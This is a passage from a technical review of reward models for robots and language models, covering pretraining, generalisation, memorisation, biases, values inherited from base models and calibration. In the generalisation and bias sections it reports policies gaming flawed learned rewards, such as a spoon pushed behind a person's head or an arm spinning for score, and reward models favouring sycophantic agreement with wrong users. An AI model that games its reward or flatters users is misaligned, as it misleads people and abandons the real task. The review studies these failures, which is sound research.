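| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward's model did much better than Gemini on both tasks. On the drawer task, it differed from the human by only two trials out of 20, which could easily be chance.

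All 22 models in that benchmark are pretrained, so the benchmark does not show how a network trained from scratch would have done on the same data. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Robometer*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on over a million recordings covering 21 kinds of robot. The model learned to estimate progress in each frame, and it also learned from comparisons generated without human labellers. For example, a successful attempt ranked above a failed one at the same task, and a recording played forwards ranked above one in which part of the action ran backwards.

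Liang and colleagues tested replacing Qwen3-VL with a scaled-up version of ReWiND, an earlier design for robot reward models that is not built on a large vision-language model. The replacement performed much worse on every measure, even with a very large set of robot recordings to train on. But the two models differed in architecture as well as starting weights, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

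Research groups differ in how much of the vision-language model they retrain. *Large Reward Models* (2026) describes separate models for judging which of two video frames is better, whether a task is complete, and how much progress the robot has made. Training updates only low-rank adapters in the first two models. In the progress model, it also updates the vision layers, which RoboReward kept frozen.

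### What pretraining has to teach

Pretraining saved the most labels when it had already taught the network to compute what the new reward depended on. In another of Hejna and Sadigh's experiments, the Half-Cheetah robot had to run at 1.5 metres per second, and the reward model was pretrained on ten other target speeds between 0.25 and 2.75. The pretrained model needed about 100 comparisons, while PEBBLE did not get close to the same performance with 1,000.

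Wang and colleagues point out that the accuracy of CLIP-style rewards depends heavily on how well the camera images match the model's pretraining data. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) makes the same point, and describes how researchers trained CLIP further on a large collection of Minecraft videos so that it could reward tasks such as collecting wood. Further training improves the match but can take a lot of computation.

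Training on images from the right game is not enough, however. Ibarz and colleagues trained their reward model to agree with its own past versions on unlabelled images from the game it had to judge, but this helped little. The agent in Bleeding Edge also trained on the right game, but it had to predict what a human player would do next. The player's position and direction help predict that, and they also determine whether the player reaches the chosen jumppad. Training a network to agree with its past versions doesn't require it to learn either.

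Pretraining can also push a reward model towards the wrong behaviour. In Hejna and Sadigh's door-closing task, with a person providing the labels, PEBBLE made reasonable progress, probably because slamming the arm into the door is enough to close it. The pretrained reward model instead encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh suspect pretraining constrained the reward model too much. They also expect training from scratch to work better when a new task is very different from the earlier ones, but did not test this.

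Further training on badly chosen data can make a pretrained model worse. Most of the recordings available to Lee and colleagues showed successful attempts, and the natural failures all came from RoboArena, a collection that uses a single type of robot. The table shows how the choice of training data affected their 4-billion-parameter model.

| Further training | Average error, all robots | Average error, RoboArena |
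|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| RoboArena and successful recordings from other robots | 1.45 | 0.80 |
| The same, plus successful videos paired with wrong instructions | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus videos cut off before the task was finished | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Without the artificial failures, further training improved the grades on RoboArena but made them much worse overall. This is probably because every training example from the other robots had the top grade, so the model could learn to grade those robots highly whatever they did. Pretraining had given it some ability to recognise failure, but these examples apparently taught it to disregard failures.

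None of these studies varied how well the pretraining matched the reward while holding everything else fixed. The agent in Bleeding Edge had far more pretraining data than the CIFAR classifier, and that data was also more relevant. But a large model is not essential, since Hejna and Sadigh achieved their twentyfold saving with a network small enough to have been used in the 2017 experiments.

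## Generalisation to data the labels did not cover

A reward model has to score far more behaviour than people label. Researchers test how well it does this in three ways. They test it on new pairs from the same source as the training data, with the same tasks, policies and labellers. They change the tasks, the labellers or the models that write the responses. Or they train a policy on the reward model's scores and check whether the policy's new behaviour is as good as those scores suggest. This last test is usually the hardest, because the policy moves towards whatever scores highest, including behaviour that no labeller has seen.

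A reward model can do well on pairs from the same source as its training data for the wrong reason. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of to get the coin, and ordinary levels don't reveal the difference. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for a reward model that makes the same kind of mistake.

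### Small networks that pass their own tests

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained small reward networks from scratch for three simulated robots: an arm that had to reach a target, a robot that fed a person with a spoon, and a robot that scratched an itch on a person's arm. Each network had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units.

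The researchers produced behaviour of varying quality by replacing 0% to 100% of an expert policy's actions with random ones. They recorded 324 attempts per task and used the true reward to label every possible pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons with no labelling errors. Another 60 attempts gave 1,770 test pairs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

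| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Policy's success with the learned reward | Policy's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The policies failed despite sufficient training. In the reaching task, the unsuccessful policy received an average total of 45.0 under the learned reward, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. The unsuccessful policy had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored higher.

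In the feeding task, almost every recorded attempt approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. Both quantities are 10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, but when it is 10 cm behind, the distance is still 10 and the signed difference is −10, which the learned reward scores higher than reaching the mouth. The policy therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The test pairs could not reveal this mistake because they came from the same kind of attempt.

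The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. Its speed had a slight positive correlation with reward in the training data, so the policy got a high score by spinning the arm much faster than in any recorded attempt.

More labels of the same kind raised success only in the feeding task, from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. In the scratching task, success never rose above about 1%.

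Changing the network's inputs had larger effects. The reaching policy improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that did not affect the true reward, such as the arm's speed. The scratching policy improved drastically when they added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch. This could be computed from the positions and forces already in the input, but the network had not learned to combine them.

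These two results suggest that pretraining could help or hurt. A pretrained model may already compute a complicated feature like "scratched", but it also supplies thousands of features irrelevant to the preference, and some of them will correlate with the labels by chance. In the Bleeding Edge experiment described earlier, pretrained features helped the reward model avoid a misleading pattern.

### Training a second policy on the same reward

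A learned reward can also work for the policy trained alongside it but fail for a new one. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this by freezing the reward model and using it to train new policies from random weights.

Their main experiment used the Half-Cheetah robot, 2,000 simulated comparisons and a reward network with two layers of 256 units. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original policy trained while the reward model was learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting they did ten runs and trained five new policies on each resulting reward. Longer training improved the original policy but made the new ones worse.

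This is probably because a policy that improves quickly produces mostly clips of skilled running. With 8 million steps, nearly all the comparisons were between good clips, so few labels covered the clumsy movements that every new policy starts with. The original policy had passed through that stage early on and no longer needed guidance on those movements.

Tien and colleagues got a better result on Half-Cheetah. With 7,140 comparisons, their learned reward gave the expert policy about the same score as the policy trained on that reward, and with 52,326 it scored the expert clearly higher. They attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. But their clips also ranged from expert to random behaviour, so their labels covered the clumsy movements missing from McKinney's. They also used many more labels than McKinney, so comparing the two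 studies doesn't show how much the coverage mattered.

Averaging an ensemble of reward networks can reduce the problem. In a small grid world with two rooms, where the policy earned reward for staying in one of them, new policies trained on a single reward network sometimes earned almost nothing. Every new policy trained on the average of five networks did at least as well as the original. The original policies had rarely visited the other room, so the labels hardly constrained the scores there, and a single network sometimes scored a square in that room very highly. Different networks tended to make this mistake in different places, so averaging reduced it. McKinney and colleagues did not test whether ensembles also fix the Half-Cheetah failures.

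*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a method that uses feedback to correct a flawed reward function. It reports that new policies trained on the corrected rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar monitoring and a pandemic. But the blood-sugar policy got worse when it trained for much longer than the policy used during the correction.

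Narrow data can cause such failures even when the network isn't trained on comparisons. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a network learned to predict a grid world's true reward from an expert's behaviour. In a changed version of the world, it would have rewarded a policy for going to an object that destroys the goal.

### Pretrained models and new labellers

Language reward models also lose accuracy when the source of the data changes, even if the task stays the same. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) collected 5,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier collected a much larger set for the same task, using different labellers and summaries from different models. Scheurer's team trained the same 13-billion-parameter language model separately on each set and tested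 each resulting model on both. A summary's score was the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the summary was excellent.

| Training data | Accuracy on Scheurer's validation set | Accuracy on Stiennon's test set |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 comparisons from Scheurer | 73.4% | 61.9% |
| 90,000 comparisons from Stiennon | 68.6% | 69.3% |

On each set, the model trained on data from the same source did better. On Scheurer's validation set, a model trained on 5,000 comparisons from the same source did better than one trained on 18 times as many from elsewhere, and a model trained on only 1,000 from the same source came close, at 67.2%.

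The 4.8-point advantage on that set is uncertain, because each figure has a standard error of about 2 points and the team used the same validation set to choose the best version of its reward model. On a separate set of 200 comparisons, the two models scored 69.5% and 69.0%. The 7.4-point gap on Stiennon's test set is much more certain, because the standard errors there are only 0.2 points. Scheurer's labellers agreed with one another only about 70% of the time, so accuracy far above 75% was unlikely.

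A change of task can reduce a reward model's accuracy more than a change of labellers. For example, the reward models that Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics performed close to chance on chat and code.

Collecting labels from more people seems to help. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on users' reactions to chatbot answers in real conversations. When they compared datasets of equal size, the one from ten times as many users consistently gave the better reward model.

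### What a reward model memorises

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for shortcuts by training the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of a dataset. Each comparison was in the training data for 20 of these runs and absent from the other five. They measured how much the reward model depended on having seen a comparison:

$$\text{memorisation} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{seen in training}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{not seen})$$

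If the model gets a comparison right 95% of the time after training on it, but only 30% of the time without training on it, the comparison has a score of 0.65. A high score usually means that the comparison is an exception to the general rule the model has learned.

One study of memorisation in reward models used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and two datasets, PRISM and Community. In PRISM, the responses to the opening message of a conversation came from 21 different chat models, and the strongest predictor of memorisation was which models had written the two responses. The reward model had learned to recognise the styles of popular chat models and score them highly, so it had to memorise the cases in which a person preferred a response from an unpopular one. This shortcut works well on held-out data from the same 21 models but helps little in comparing two responses from one new model.

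In Community, all the responses to a message came from the same model, so the reward model could not use this shortcut. But it did much worse on unseen comparisons from users with at most a secondary education. These users did not differ from the others in their English or the topics they discussed, but nearly all had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues think the reward model memorised traits of that group.

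The reward models also relied on the broad rules that longer responses are better and that complying with a request is better than refusing. They often had to memorise comparisons in which the person preferred a short answer or a refusal.

Surprisingly, the models fitted the training comparisons most closely when people had a strong preference, even though these should have been the easiest to predict from general rules. On unseen comparisons, the strength of the preference made little difference. One explanation is that the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens, even when the order is already right. In PRISM, the training loss also used the strength of each preference directly, which may account for part of the effect, but the same pattern appeared in Community, where the loss did not use preference strength.

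All of these are correlations, and five runs per unseen comparison give noisy estimates. A smaller version of the experiment with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions.

### Length, order, flattery and style

Better training data has changed some of these biases without removing them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one built on DeBERTa, a pretrained text encoder.

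One test for length bias used correct answers to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and versions of them that a language model had expanded to an average of 477 words. It measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above an incorrect one of ordinary length. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when both answers were of ordinary length, but it usually scored the correct answer higher when that answer had been expanded. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the bias towards length, and apparently overcorrected.

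Moving the correct answer among the four positions in a multiple-choice list changed results by 2% to 28%. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

The test for sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user, used only questions that the reward model got right without a hint. It then added a suggestion from the user to each question. An ideal model would agree with all of the correct suggestions and none of the wrong ones.

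| Reward model | Agreement when the user is wrong | Agreement when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The three Skywork models had the same training procedure, so the differences between them probably come from their base models.

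Fein and colleagues also found that every reward model favoured or penalised text typical of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value with some language models.

Some of these biases have a simple remedy. The researchers averaged the last-token embeddings of long answers and of short ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from every embedding before it reached the reward head. For a linear head with weights $w$, the new score is

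$$r_{\text{new}} = w \cdot h - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

The method subtracts the part of the score that comes from the length direction, and it requires no retraining. In the DeBERTa model, subtracting a length direction found using mathematics answers reduced the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. The same method reduced the penalty for expressing uncertainty and, in some models, the effect of answer order. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point.

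Removing the direction for agreement did not fix sycophancy. It made the models agree less with users who were right as well as those who were wrong, or caused other problems. A reward model needs to detect agreement to recognise a correct answer that the user has also given, so the useful signal and the bias overlap.

### Scores on current benchmarks

RewardBench 2 tests generalisation more strictly than the original RewardBench because about 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased messages from real users. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. In early 2026, Fein and colleagues still listed the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 as the leader. The table breaks down that model's average score of 84.1, as reported by Malik and colleagues.

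| Part of RewardBench 2 | Score |
|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 98.4 |
| Safety | 96.7 |
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 |
| Several equally good answers | 81.2 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 |
| Following precise instructions | 66.3 |

The weakest area includes instructions such as answering without the letter "u". A fluent, helpful answer fails this instruction if it contains a single "u", so general quality does not show whether an answer complies.

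RewardBench 2 scores also predict how well a reward model chooses among answers. Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers to each question in several other benchmarks and had 113 reward models pick the best. The average quality of a model's picks had a correlation of 0.87 with its score. As noted earlier, the link was much weaker when the reward models were used to train a policy.

Other tests set style against correctness. Peng and colleagues compared eight established reward models that scored between 84.8 and 95.1 on the original RewardBench. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where length and formatting can mislead the reward model, they scored between 42.1 and 62.8, and guessing would score 50. One model with 27 billion parameters scored 94.3 on RewardBench but 42.1 on the hard part, so it relied on style enough to do worse than chance. Peng's own 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.0 on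 RewardBench and 69.7 on the hard part, perhaps because real users complain about long answers that are wrong. The comparison did not include Skywork-Reward-V2.

### How fine-tuning damages general features

Training on comparisons can make a pretrained model generalise less well, because the new reward head's random weights distort the embeddings early in training. If all the comparisons are about everyday English conversation, training changes the embeddings of such conversations and the head adapts to these changes. The embeddings of legal questions in German may change differently, so the head can score those questions wrongly even if their original embeddings contained all the necessary information.

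Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to limit this damage by keeping the original word-prediction layer next to the reward head. Both use the same embeddings, and training minimises a combined loss:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

Here $L_{\text{reward}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two losses. In the simplest version, $L_{\text{text}}$ falls as the model becomes more likely to write the response that people chose. The embeddings must therefore stay useful for writing text as well as scoring it.

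The test used a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training source and on two other sets. One is HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the other is a set of human judgements of answers to the MT-Bench questions.

| Comparisons | Method | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Frozen base model | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
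| 40,000 | Ordinary training | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen base model | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary training | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 400,000 comparisons, the text loss added 1.1 points on test data from the same source as the training data and 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment, so testing only on same-source data would have missed most of the benefit. A model trained with the text loss on 40,000 comparisons beat one trained without it on 400,000 on both test sets from other sources, but not on the same-source data.

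Freezing the base model avoids damage to its features, yet it gave the lowest accuracy in every column. Fine-tuning therefore did more good than harm, even on unfamiliar data. The text loss kept the benefit of fine-tuning and apparently reduced the harm. It may also have helped by training the model to write the preferred responses, which gives it extra information about what people like. Yang and colleagues did not compare it with a loss on unrelated text, which would have separated the two effects.

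## Preferences inherited from the base model

A reward model inherits preferences as well as features from its base model. When asked to name the greatest thing ever in one word, Meta's Llama models are more likely than Google's Gemma models to answer "freedom", and Gemma models are more likely to answer "love". Reward models built on Llama and Gemma keep some of this difference even after training on identical comparisons, so their scores reflect both the base model's preferences and those in the labels. A reward network trained from scratch starts with random weights, so it has no such preferences to inherit.

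### Scoring every possible answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search. The researchers gave a reward model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2 about 256,000, including pieces of words, emoji and fragments of computer code. Each token needs its own pass through the model, but the search is certain to find the highest-scoring one. Covering every two-token answer would take about 16 billion passes for Llama.

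Researchers tested ten public reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. Two of these, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, shared a developer and preference data. The Gemma model gave its top scores to variations of "love", and the Llama model to variations of "freedom".

Across all ten reward models, whether two models shared a base model explained 27% of the variation in how similar their rankings were. But three of the four Gemma models were in the leaderboard's top five, and every Llama model was tenth or lower. Once the analysis included leaderboard position, the base model explained very little additional variation. Separating the effect of the base model from that of leaderboard position requires comparing reward models that differ only in their base model.

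### Agency and communion

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), the same group, with some new members, looked for a pattern in the words. They used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency words are about individual goals, such as "success", "ability" and "freedom", and communion words are about relationships, such as "love", "family" and "friendship". They put 54 versions of the question to the ten reward models, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and compared how highly each model ranked the two groups of words.

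Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did as answers to the positive questions, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the question asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. This rules out the simplest explanation, that each family scores certain words highly whatever the question.

Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was between 0.40 and 0.43. If the results followed bell curves, a random result from the higher group would exceed a random result from the lower group about 61% of the time. The difference is therefore consistent but moderate. It is also only relative, because both models' top-scoring tokens included more communion words than agency words on average. The top ten included 2.3 agency words and 3.7 communion words for a Llama-based model, and no agency words and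 5 communion words for a Gemma-based model.

The families also differed in how they ranked words from a second dictionary, of moral terms. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative questions, so the other results are harder to interpret as differences in values.

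### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited this pattern, the language models they started from should show it too. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. They found the same pattern in both the chat versions and the versions with only next-word pretraining.

They also compared the two families without choosing the words in advance. The earlier formula for an implicit reward works for any two language models if one treats the second as a trained version of the first. A plain log ratio gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever write, however. If Gemma gives a token a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a billion, the log ratio is 6.9. A word that goes from 10% to 40% has a log ratio of only 1.4. Christian and colleagues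 therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

$$s = \frac{p+q}{2}\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

Here $p$ is Gemma's probability for the token and $q$ is Llama's. The common word now scores 0.35 and the rare token almost zero. To test the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and the measure picked them out.

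Among the 85,517 tokens that Llama and Gemma share, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. The researchers then paired each of seven Llama 3 models with each of three Gemma 2 models, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap usually grew with model size. Part of that growth may come from the weighting, since a model that puts more probability on a single answer gets larger scores.

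### Same comparisons, different base models

The ten public reward models also differed in size and training data. To remove these differences, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. They used low-rank adapters and made two passes through the comparisons. One pair of models trained on about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork's public dataset. Others trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback, a separate collection.

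The reward heads started with random weights, so neither model could systematically favour love or freedom before training. The preference probably comes from the base model's embeddings. Training raises the score of features that the chosen responses share in those embeddings, and "love" may be closer to those features in Gemma than in Llama. Christian and colleagues do not identify the exact mechanism.

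In the Skywork run, the gap between the two models was widest at the first snapshot, after 1,000 training steps, or 16,000 comparisons. It then narrowed as agency words such as "choice" rose in the Gemma model's ranking and communion words such as "families" rose in the Llama model's. About a third of the way through training, the rankings levelled off with a gap remaining. The gap narrowed little after that, although the models were still on their first pass through the data and trained on thousands of new comparisons.

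More data helped in the other runs. Reducing the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and the source of the comparisons mattered little. This threshold is rough because each amount of data had one model per base, trained with a fixed random seed. The gap was still large in the models that Yang and colleagues trained with a text loss on over 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that loss preserves more of the base model.

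The reward model built on a third base model, Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's. Its gap did not narrow during the Skywork run, and with 106,000 comparisons the model still differed from the other two.

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write in a particular style with 5,000 labels, far fewer than any of these runs used. If the same pattern holds with so few labels, the reward models that save the most labels through pretraining also inherit the most from the base model.

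These controlled runs used only small models and tracked only agency and communion. Training with adapters may also have kept the models closer to their base models than full training would have. Nearly all the evidence comes from one-word answers, although a search in the 2025 work for longer high-scoring answers found similar patterns. Christian and colleagues did not train policies on these reward models, so it is unknown how much the difference would affect a chat assistant's writing.

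Differences between base models also seem to persist when language models, rather than reward models, are trained on preference data. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, asked models what a person would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. From the answers, they estimated how much each model prioritized being informative, being kind and making a good impression. They trained Qwen and Llama models on two preference datasets with two training methods. Most of the change in these priorities came in the first quarter of training. The choice of dataset affected the priorities, but Qwen continued to prioritize being informative more than Llama did.

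Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two base models on each other's instruction data and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a higher estimate after seeing a high number. The resulting models grouped more by base model than by instruction data, though neither explained most of the variation. Grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by data scored 0.03, on a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means perfectly separate ones.

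### Common words and rejected words

Christian and colleagues (2025) also found that reward models tend to give higher scores to words that are more common in English. Positive words are more common than negative ones, which could produce this result for a question about the best thing, so the researchers repeated the analysis while controlling for each word's sentiment. The table shows how many of the ten reward models had a statistically significant preference for common words.

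| Question asks for | Without controlling for sentiment | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing | 10 | 2 |
| The greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| The worst thing | 7 | 8 |

Sentiment explains much of the effect for the positive questions but none of it for the negative one. Christian and colleagues suspect that the effect carries over from pretraining, since a model trained to predict text learns to give common words a high probability. People may also prefer familiar words as answers. The effect has exceptions. One Gemma-based model gave some of its highest scores to "sonder", a word that a writer invented in 2012.

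Some unwanted preferences probably come from the labels rather than the base model. Christian and colleagues compared the reward models with EloEverything, a website where over 12,000 visitors had ranked Wikipedia topics by choosing between pairs. Visitors placed "Black people" around 200th out of more than 7,000 topics, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The researchers attribute this to words for minority groups appearing disproportionately often in the harmful responses that labellers reject, so that training lowers the scores of the words themselves. The site's visitors are not a representative sample, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

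### A bias to remove, or knowledge to use

One can see inherited preferences as a bias, because a developer collects comparisons so that the labellers' preferences determine the scores. Choosing Llama or Gemma as the base model should not change the result. If two reward models learn from the same comparisons but rank freedom and love differently, at least one misrepresents the labellers' preferences.

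Removing such a bias may be difficult. Fein and colleagues subtracted a length direction from the embeddings, but the same method did not work for sycophancy. They expect it to fail for preferences about writing style too, because style is entangled with content. They also warn that a reward model may inflate the scores of a policy that writes like the reward model's own base model. This could help explain why Malik and colleagues' policies did worse when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy, since a mismatched reward model might push the policy towards an unfamiliar style instead of better answers.

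The other view is that these preferences are part of the prior knowledge that lets a reward model learn from only a few thousand labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses no human labels. Its algorithm starts with a few random labels and searches for a set in which the pretrained model can predict each label from the others. It also rules out contradictions, such as labeling A better than B and B better than A.

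A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on its own labels agreed with the majority of four human judges on 68.0% of pairs of chatbot answers, compared with 65.5% when the same model was trained on labels from individual people. The team then labelled 5,000 comparisons with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet and trained a reward model on them. The resulting chat assistant scored as well on average as one trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. However, the scores came from another Claude reward model, which may share some of the same inherited preferences.

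Wen and colleagues also built a test that their method could not pass, in which an imagined person always prefers poems that mention the sun. The pretrained model had no information about this preference, and the method did no better than chance.

The two views are compatible, because in both, the base model supplies preferences that the labels leave open. This is useful when those preferences match what the labellers want, as they often do for helpfulness. Llama and Gemma lead to different preferences between freedom and love, and Christian and colleagues did not test which was closer to the labellers' own views.

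### What random weights bring instead

A reward network trained from scratch inherits no values from a base model, but its random starting weights affect its scores where labels are missing. For example, in the grid world of McKinney and colleagues, different networks overrated different squares.

Pretrained models also have random differences of this kind. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained the text model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then turned each copy into a reward model five times, using different seeds. On held-out summaries from the same source as the training data, the 25 reward models of each size had similar accuracy, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when picking the best of 16 new outputs from a policy,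 two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often.

Differences between seeds have no consistent direction, so averaging several networks tends to cancel them out. But the preference for agency appeared across Llama versions and sizes, so averaging several Llama-based reward models would not remove it.

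## Calibration and uncertainty

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between a reward model's scores for two responses gives the probability that a person prefers one to the other. The model can rank the responses correctly and still get this probability wrong. Researchers who know how reliable each score is can ask people to label the pairs the model is unsure about, and can keep a policy from optimizing for scores that are probably wrong. Pretraining makes it harder in one way to judge reliability by comparing reward models, because models that start from the same pretrained weights tend to make the same mistakes.

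### Expected calibration error

A reward model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often people agree with it. To check this, researchers sort held-out comparisons into groups by predicted probability. In each group, they compare the average prediction with the share of pairs in which the person chose the response the model favoured. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

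$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed}_m - \text{predicted}_m\,\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of comparisons in group $m$ and $n$ is the total. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 comparisons. Its last column is explained below.

| Comparisons | Average prediction | People agreed | Gap | Prediction after dividing scores by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 55% | 54% | 1 point | 53% |
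| 400 | 70% | 65% | 5 points | 64% |
| 300 | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 81% |

The ECE is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 10$, or 5.3 percentage points. This model is overconfident, because people agree with it less often than it predicts.

Preference datasets often list the chosen response first. Counting pairs only in that order would make the first response win 100% of the time in every group, whatever the model predicted. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, therefore counts every pair in both orders. A 90% prediction for A over B also counts as a 10% prediction for B over A. Grouping pairs by the response the model favours, as in the table, has the same effect.

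A reward model can have a low ECE without being useful. A model that predicted 50% for every pair would have an ECE of zero if each pair counts once in each order, but it couldn't rank anything. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. A 90% prediction has a squared error of 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50% prediction always has a squared error of 0.25.

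### Why the scale of the scores matters

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2 between two scores means an 88% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. Doubling every score makes the gap 4 and the probability 98%. The ranking stays the same, so accuracy does too, but if people prefer the higher-scoring response 88% of the time, the model is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

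Training normally pushes the scale of the rewards towards the right value. On pairs where people choose the favoured response 88% of the time, a reward gap of 2 gives the lowest average loss. But a network that has memorised its training labels tends to keep widening the gaps, and so becomes overconfident on new pairs.

The usual repair is temperature scaling, which divides every score by a constant $T$ after training:

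$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{T}\right)$$

Researchers choose the $T$ that gives the best probabilities on held-out comparisons. A value above 1 moves every prediction towards 50%. In the invented example, a $T$ of 1.5 lowers the ECE from 5.3 points to about 1.1. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) applies the method to reward models that score each step of a solution. It notes that the method preserves the ranking and changes only how extreme the probabilities are. The method therefore can't correct a reward model that prefers the wrong response.

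Temperature scaling also makes it fairer to compare reward models, because it corrects the overall scale of each model's scores. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits a separate temperature for each model on 11,026 comparisons, then tests the resulting probabilities on 11,535 others with different prompts.

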